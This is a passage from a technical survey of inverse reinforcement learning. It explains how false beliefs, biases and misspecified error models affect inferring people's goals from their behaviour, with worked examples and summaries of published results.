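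Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show that a variable like this can test whether firms' beliefs are accurate. Suppose a café chain is deciding whether to open in a town where a rival might also open. The chain's log odds of opening are α − δb, where α is how attractive the town would be without the rival, δ is how much the rival's presence would reduce that attractiveness, and b is the probability the chain assigns to the rival opening. The rival's rent is such a variable because it affects the rival's decision but not the chain's own costs.

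| Rival's rent | How often the rival opens | Chain's log odds with accurate beliefs (α = 2, δ = 3) | Chain's observed log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 80% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| High | 20% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The rival's actual rate of opening at medium rent is exactly halfway between its rates at low and high rent. If the chain's beliefs were accurate, its log odds at medium rent would also be halfway, whatever α and δ were. They are only a sixth of the way from the low-rent value to the high-rent value, so at least one of the chain's beliefs must be wrong.

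The test can't show where the error is. A further result in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* requires reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at several values of the special variable. For example, if the researcher knows that the chain's beliefs are right at low and high rents, its log odds at medium rent imply that it expects the rival to open 70% of the time.

The test does not detect some false beliefs. A chain that thinks the rival opens 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and would lose three times as much from competition, has exactly the same log odds as the table gives for accurate beliefs (with α now 5). Good exclusion restrictions are also hard to find. A rival's rent tends to rise when the whole town becomes more expensive, which raises the chain's rent too.

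### Bets and direct questions

Someone who chooses between a sure 4 euros and a bet that pays 10 euros if it rains should take the bet when they think the chance of rain is above 40%. If they take the sure money on days when it rains 60% of the time, they are underestimating the chance of rain. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) develops a general theory of how choices, combined with later events, can reveal incorrect beliefs. This inference works when the value of a prize doesn't depend on what happens. An ice-cream seller who values money twice as much on rainy days should take the bet at any chance above 25%, and a learner that didn't know this would overestimate how much rain the seller expects.

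The most direct solution is to ask people what they expect, and this can change conclusions about what they want. *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014) studied adult smokers using their own estimates of their chances of survival. These estimates depended less on smoking and health than actual mortality did, and more on factors such as age and how long their parents had lived. A model that assumed accurate beliefs underestimated how much the smokers cared about their health and how far ahead they thought, because it attributed some of the effects of their mistaken beliefs to a lack of concern.

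An and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have such answers and can't collect them for old data. Answers are also a kind of behaviour, so a learner needs assumptions to interpret them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. Asking people for predictions seems safer than asking about their values. A cart driver may not be able to describe the joystick's strength, but they can point to where they expect a push of 3 to take the cart, and the learner can check that prediction against what the driver does next.

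### People who don't bother to check

Some mistakes happen because finding out would take too much effort. In models of rational inattention, a person starts with some idea of how good each option is and can pay to learn more, so they check only as much as seems worthwhile. The best strategy leads to a modified softmax rule:

$$P_j=\frac{P^0_j\,\exp(v_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k P^0_k\,\exp(v_k/\lambda)}$$

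Here v_j is the true value of option j, and λ is the cost of information, which corresponds to 1/β. The new term, P⁰_j, is the chance of choosing option j averaged over everything the person thinks might be true, so it depends on what they believed before checking.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two equally good laptops but thinks the first brand is usually better, so P⁰ is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. They will buy the first 80% of the time. A learner using the ordinary softmax rule would infer that the buyer values the first laptop about 1.39λ more than the second.

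Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, show what a researcher can recover when the buyer's initial beliefs are unknown and possibly wrong. They separate what the buyer already knows, such as the price, from what the buyer has to look up, such as how often the laptop breaks. If reliability changes but everything the buyer knew in advance stays the same, P⁰ also stays the same, and the log odds change by the difference in value divided by λ, whatever the buyer believed at first. The researcher can therefore recover how much reliability matters and how λ varies between situations, after choosing a unit for value.

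That last condition is another case of the scale problem. The researcher can find that the cost of information is twice as high when buyers are in a hurry, but can't compare that cost between two people without assuming that a unit of value means the same to both.

Prices are harder because a price change affects both v and P⁰. Kristensen and Zhu can fully recover the effect of price if they know the buyer's initial beliefs. Otherwise, they have to assume that the effect has a particular form and that they already know one of its components. If everything else is known, they can also recover the initial beliefs, right or wrong. If buyers differ in ways the researcher can't see, this works only if the researcher assumes that the buyers' beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

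All these results require the researcher to know which facts the buyer knew in advance and which they had to look up. A purchase doesn't show, for example, whether the buyer had read a review. Kristensen and Zhu say they know of no way to work out from the data which facts the buyer already knew.

### Changing the environment

New environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. If the technician tells the office worker about the lift's new wiring, the worker will still go to the fifth floor, and the learner can reject the reward that predicts endless rides. According to Villin and colleagues, Cao's paper and later work show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover a reward, apart from a constant added to the reward for every state and action. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the learner would have 60 numbers to work out 40 rewards.

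This requires a known choice rule and accurate beliefs. If any planner is possible, more environments don't help. The learner can treat them as parts of one environment whose state includes which lift the person is in, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. A person who wants the opposite of what the office worker wants, and always acts against their own goal, will behave just as the office worker does in both lifts.

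Restricting the planner to the softmax rule doesn't help much if the person's beliefs are still unconstrained. If the person forms new beliefs in each environment, each one adds 360 unknown numbers and only 30 known ones. If nobody tells them that the environment has changed, they will at first follow their old policy because they still hold their old beliefs, so the learner gets no new information. Changing the environment helps when the person understands the change and the learner knows that they do.

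Villin and colleagues make these assumptions and ask which environments a learner should choose so that it needs fewer demonstrations. They also assume that the learner is given β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each later demonstration, it calculates how sensitive behaviour in each environment would be to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and chooses the environment where that sensitivity is greatest.

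After the first phase, the error provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In environments outside the original set, an additional error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, because some parts of the reward never affected behaviour in the environments it could choose from.

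In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Active choice helped most when some environments were near duplicates and others were unusual. After 100 demonstrations in sets like these, the largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for active choice, 0.196 for taking turns, and 0.244 for a learner that had used only one environment. When all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, active choice was only slightly better than taking turns (0.029 against 0.032).

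The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. A human's wandering would be harder to interpret, because the person might be indifferent, lost, or still looking for a way through.

The simulated expert understood each new maze at once, but people need time to learn how an environment works. Aguirregabiria notes that firms' beliefs are more likely to be wrong in new markets and after changes in regulation, and the same is probably true of someone using an unfamiliar joystick. A learner that keeps changing the environment may therefore collect demonstrations when people's beliefs are most likely to be wrong. Letting people practise first would help, but it would take up some of the time saved by choosing environments carefully.

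## What happens when the learner's account of the errors is wrong

No error model fits a person exactly. Suppose the cart driver expects the cart to move 1.1 units for each unit of push, but the learner thinks the driver expects 1. The driver wants to stop at 3, so they push 2.73, and the learner concludes that the goal is 2.73. A 10% mistake about the belief leads to a 9% mistake about the goal, which may not matter much.

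The damage stays small because this learner considers only goals of the form "stop at a certain position". If a learner considers a wider range of goals, an equally small mistake can do a lot of damage.

### Harmless and harmful mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes in an error model are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data, so it can determine the person's policy exactly. It then infers a reward that would produce this policy if the error model were right. A mistake is harmless if the inferred reward always has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

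If the learner assumes that people act optimally, every mistake harms its inference. The learner does better if it assumes that people choose by the softmax rule and value the future as if they will never err. The inferred reward then has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward, provided the person takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the rest. The person's noise doesn't have to follow the softmax rule.

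Under the stricter standard, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong choice precision β, because the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward. (The learner at the ten forks had only two goals to choose from and couldn't rescale them, so a wrong β led it to the wrong goal.)

Nearly all standard models fail both standards if the learner is wrong about the dynamics the person believes in. Suppose a button leads to one of two outcomes, and the learner assumes that the person thinks they are equally likely. The person's choices depend on the average reward they expect, so the learner can infer the average but not how it divides between the outcomes. Rewards of 0 and 2, for example, have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. If the outcomes really are equally likely, both pairs lead to the same choices, so it doesn't matter which the learner picks.

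But suppose the chances are really 90% and 10%, and the person knows it. Rewards of 0 and 2 now average 0.2, while rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1. Someone with rewards of 1 and 1 would press the button rather than take a sure 0.5. A machine that had settled on rewards of 0 and 2 would take the 0.5 as soon as it learned the real chances.

A wrong discount factor causes similar trouble. Suppose a detour gives a reward of 90 now and a penalty of 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward and penalty cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can add both to any goal without changing the behaviour it predicts. With a factor of 0.95, the same detour has a net value of −5. This is more surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

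Skalse and Abate's standards require exactly the same best policies, or exactly the same ranking. They write that if the assumed dynamics are nearly right, the inferred reward will presumably lead to similar policies, but they leave that case to later work.

### How large the errors can get

The later work is less reassuring. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale called STARC. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A small distance guarantees that a machine pursuing one reward loses little under the other. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learner that picked a reward at random would have an error of about 0.5.

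They prove that an error of about 0.5 is possible however small the mistake in the dynamics or the discount factor. In the button example, if the real chances are 51% and 49% instead of even, rewards of 0 and 2 average 0.98 instead of 1, which is almost right. But rewards of −49 and 51, which also average 1 at even chances, average 0 at the real ones. A smaller mismatch requires more extreme rewards, but if the learner allows rewards of any size, some pair will always produce the same drop from 1 to 0.

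Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid where the person thinks the floor is slippery. When they try to go right, they expect to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One possible goal gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both goals reverse the signs for leftward moves, so a person who believes the floor is slippery would behave the same way under either. On a floor with good grip, a machine with the first goal would go right and a machine with the second would go left.

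Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If β is 1 and one option is better than another by 0.01, the person picks it 50.25% of the time. If it is worse by 0.01, they pick it 49.75% of the time. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of choices. Someone so close to indifferent has little to lose from a mistake, but restricting the learner to rewards above a certain size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting choices, even when the person only slightly prefers one option to another.

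All these results describe the worst case. A single pair of rewards can void an error model's guarantee, even if the learner would do well with most rewards. Few people dislike moving right but enjoy moving diagonally right, and a learner that favours simple goals would not infer such a goal. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such goals could restore some guarantees, as long as the true goal isn't one of them.

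### A case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they start with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong.

In the paper's simplest example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Their goal θ also lies between 0 and 1, and people with a high θ prefer high numbers. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ overvalue a tiny interval around 1, which makes them a billion times as likely to choose a number there. If the interval is a trillionth wide, this affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so their behaviour is nearly identical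 to what the learner assumes.

This construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to fall. It also relies on a choice that the person would hardly ever make, so Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. They then prove that the error stays under control if two conditions hold. The data must single out one best-fitting reward, and the policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve always bends downwards by at least some amount c. The guarantee is

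$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π* is the person's real policy, and π̃ is the policy the learner's error model predicts for someone with the true reward. The left side is the squared error in the inferred reward, averaged over the data sets the person might produce. The right side measures the divergence between the assumed and real behaviour in the states the person visits. Halving that divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

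Log-concavity roughly means that once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

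For false beliefs about the dynamics, they show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ_P is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities. This is proportional to the mistake, but the multiplier can be huge. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 800, so even a Δ_P of 0.01 permits a divergence of 8. In practice, the argument for optimism rests more on the experiments than on this bound.

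The researchers ran some of these tests on three small grids with lava, a goal worth an unknown amount and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The simulated demonstrators underestimated their chance of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small differences between assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

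Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one policy to imitate all ten, then gave the learner a series of error models ranging from near-optimal play to this human policy. The learner inferred the pad's position steadily more accurately as the error model approached the human policy.

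This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the learner had to infer only one number and each better error model was made by mixing in more of the correct one. A researcher who guesses at how to improve an error model may fix one mistake and introduce another.

### Why the two results differ

The guarantee from Hong and colleagues applies only when the kind of ambiguity that causes problems in Skalse and Abate is absent. It assumes strong log-concavity, which requires every change in the reward parameters to affect the person's choices. If the learner can shift reward between two outcomes of a button without changing any predicted choice, the likelihood is flat in that direction and the condition fails.

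The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this measure puts a reward and its double far apart, although they rank all policies the same way, and puts a tiny reward and its opposite close together. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because a machine may later use the reward in an environment nobody foresaw, and some environments magnify small differences between rewards. They leave better measures of similarity to future work.

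Which result matters more depends on how wide a range of goals the learner can represent. Someone who needs to infer only the position of a landing pad is in much the same situation as Hong and colleagues. Someone who trains a large neural network to represent the reward has more reason to heed Skalse and Abate's warning, because such a network can represent many of the strange goals in their counterexamples.

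### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that some kinds of irrational behaviour reveal more about a person's goal than optimal behaviour does, provided that the learner models that behaviour correctly.

Someone who never errs always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Someone who follows the softmax rule takes it more often when it is better by 3, so how often they err shows how strongly they prefer it. Systematic errors can also reveal preferences. In a driving example, a driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, while one who doesn't stays in lane.

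Chan and colleagues compared how well a learner could infer goals from rational and irrational demonstrators in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible goals. For every kind of irrationality they tried except an altered sensitivity to gains and losses, at least one setting let the learner identify the goal better after 30 steps than perfect rationality did. Strong optimism helped most. They found similar results on a more structured grid.

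They picked the best setting for each kind of error after seeing the results, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The learner also knew exactly how each simulated person went wrong. Real people's errors may therefore contain a lot of information that a learner can't yet use.

When the simulated people made systematic mistakes and the learner treated them as random noise, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. The cart driver's first push misled an undecided learner in the same way. A learner that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

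### Learning the error model from data

Researchers can try to learn the error model instead of choosing one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to model the person's planner. The network takes an environment and a reward as input and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, they can also infer the reward from an observed policy by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

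Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar environments. They add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

| | Known rewards | Near-optimal behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further assumption | The learner knows the person's goal on some tasks | The person is close to optimal |
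| How it learns the planner | Trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed | Trains the network and the rewards together, while pulling the network towards optimal planning |
| How it finds unknown rewards | Adjusts the rewards on the other tasks to fit the fixed network | Adjusts them during the same training |

The algorithm with known rewards resembles the two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues, but allows for errors in any part of planning, not only in beliefs about the dynamics. The other algorithm needs a bias towards optimal planning because the data alone can't rule out a demonstrator who has the opposite goal and always acts against it.

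The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of good and bad locations, where they could slip sideways on any move. Some gave in to nearby temptations or took long routes to avoid them. Others underestimated or overestimated the chance of slipping, or saw only nearby rewards.

Learning the planner led to more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which reduced the accuracy of the estimates by much more than learning the bias improved it, so a learner with an exact planner and a slightly wrong error model did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need to start from what researchers already know about human biases and refine it with data.

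The network's inaccuracy reflects the planners available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected it to shrink as planners improved. Even with a better network, the method would still assume that people plan the same way across tasks. The researchers call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### Good predictions and wrong goals

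A more flexible error model usually predicts behaviour better, but better predictions don't always mean that the learner has inferred the goal more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A learner that understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how people work towards it could easily predict less accurately.

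Scoring probabilities instead of counting correct predictions doesn't necessarily help. If the learner with the wrong goal gives boring work a 99% chance every day, including the last, and the learner with the right goal gives the actual behaviour a 94% chance every day, the full record of behaviour is about 1.8 times as probable under the wrong learner's model as under the right one's. The mistake becomes obvious only when circumstances change. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the learner with the wrong goal will predict that the person ignores it.

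In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners that watched her day by day. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it on day nine, this learner attributed her behaviour mostly to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate, so it learned almost nothing from the nine days. The second learner allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

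More varied data would correct some of these mistakes, but not all. For example, Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if an effective treatment became available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does in almost any situation, but he may still be addicted and wish he weren't. In that case, a machine that offered him cigarettes would not be helping him.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the worker does when a shortcut appears. They also discuss giving more weight to choices people make after careful thought, but say it remains difficult to turn this idea into a safe and practical algorithm.

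### Acting when several rewards remain possible

A learner that can't settle on one reward may still be able to act sensibly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the evidence, then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

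$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\;L(r,x)$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every reward that fits the evidence, and $L(r,x)$ is how much the machine would lose by choosing $x$ if $r$ were the true reward.

If the cart driver might want either 3 or 6, and the loss is the squared distance from the goal, the best choice is to stop at 4.5. The worst possible loss is then 2.25, compared with 9 for a machine that picks one of the goals and is wrong. Stopping at 4.5 makes sense if getting closer is always better. But if 3 and 6 are loading docks, stopping halfway is useless, and 4.5 would not be the best choice under a loss function that reflected this.

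The designers can also use the size of the worst-case loss to judge whether the machine is ready to act. If the loss is too high, they can collect more evidence first. Lazzati and Metelli developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that does this when the question is how much someone prefers one policy to another. It accepts comparisons between policies or between single attempts, as well as demonstrations with a stated bound on how far they fall short.

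In a small simulation, Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the objects she passes: 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate, from six pieces of evidence, how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The rewards that fit the evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

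The range includes negative numbers, so the evidence doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. A single best guess would not have shown this. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. If the declared bound was too tight, the worst case the learner calculates may be too optimistic.

### Checks before relying on an inferred goal

The most direct test of an error model uses tasks whose goals are known. A practitioner can fit the model on some of these tasks, then have the learner infer the goals of the rest without access to the answers. If the learner wrongly assumes that the cart driver understands the joystick, it will infer a goal of 8 when the driver was asked to stop at 4, so even one trial exposes the mistake. If the learner reports ranges that it assigns a 90% probability, about nine in ten of them should contain the true goal.

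The held-back tasks should differ from the others in the ways that real use will, for example with a loaded cart or after a week of practice. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and keeps its prior is also a useful baseline. If the full method can't beat it, the method's error model is probably doing harm.

The designers can also check their result by repeating the inference with different values for the numbers they had to assume, such as β, the discount factor and the person's beliefs. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. The exact numbers don't matter much if the machine's recommended action stays the same across the plausible values. If changing one number changes the recommendation, as it did at the ten forks when β went from 10 to 1, the designers know they need to measure that number.

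Skalse and Abate also advise examining the inferred reward. Large rewards that cancel out only under the assumed dynamics, such as −49 and 51, are a warning sign. A practitioner can check for such rewards by changing the assumed probabilities slightly and seeing whether the best plan changes. Showing the demonstrator what the machine would do in a new situation can reveal a wrong goal that predicted all their past behaviour.

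Designers can use simulated demonstrators to test the effect of errors that the learner doesn't model. For example, a designer whose model attributes errors to false beliefs could simulate people with slow reactions and measure how much the inferred goal changes. These simulations include only the errors that someone thought of, so they can miss errors that real people make on held-back tasks.
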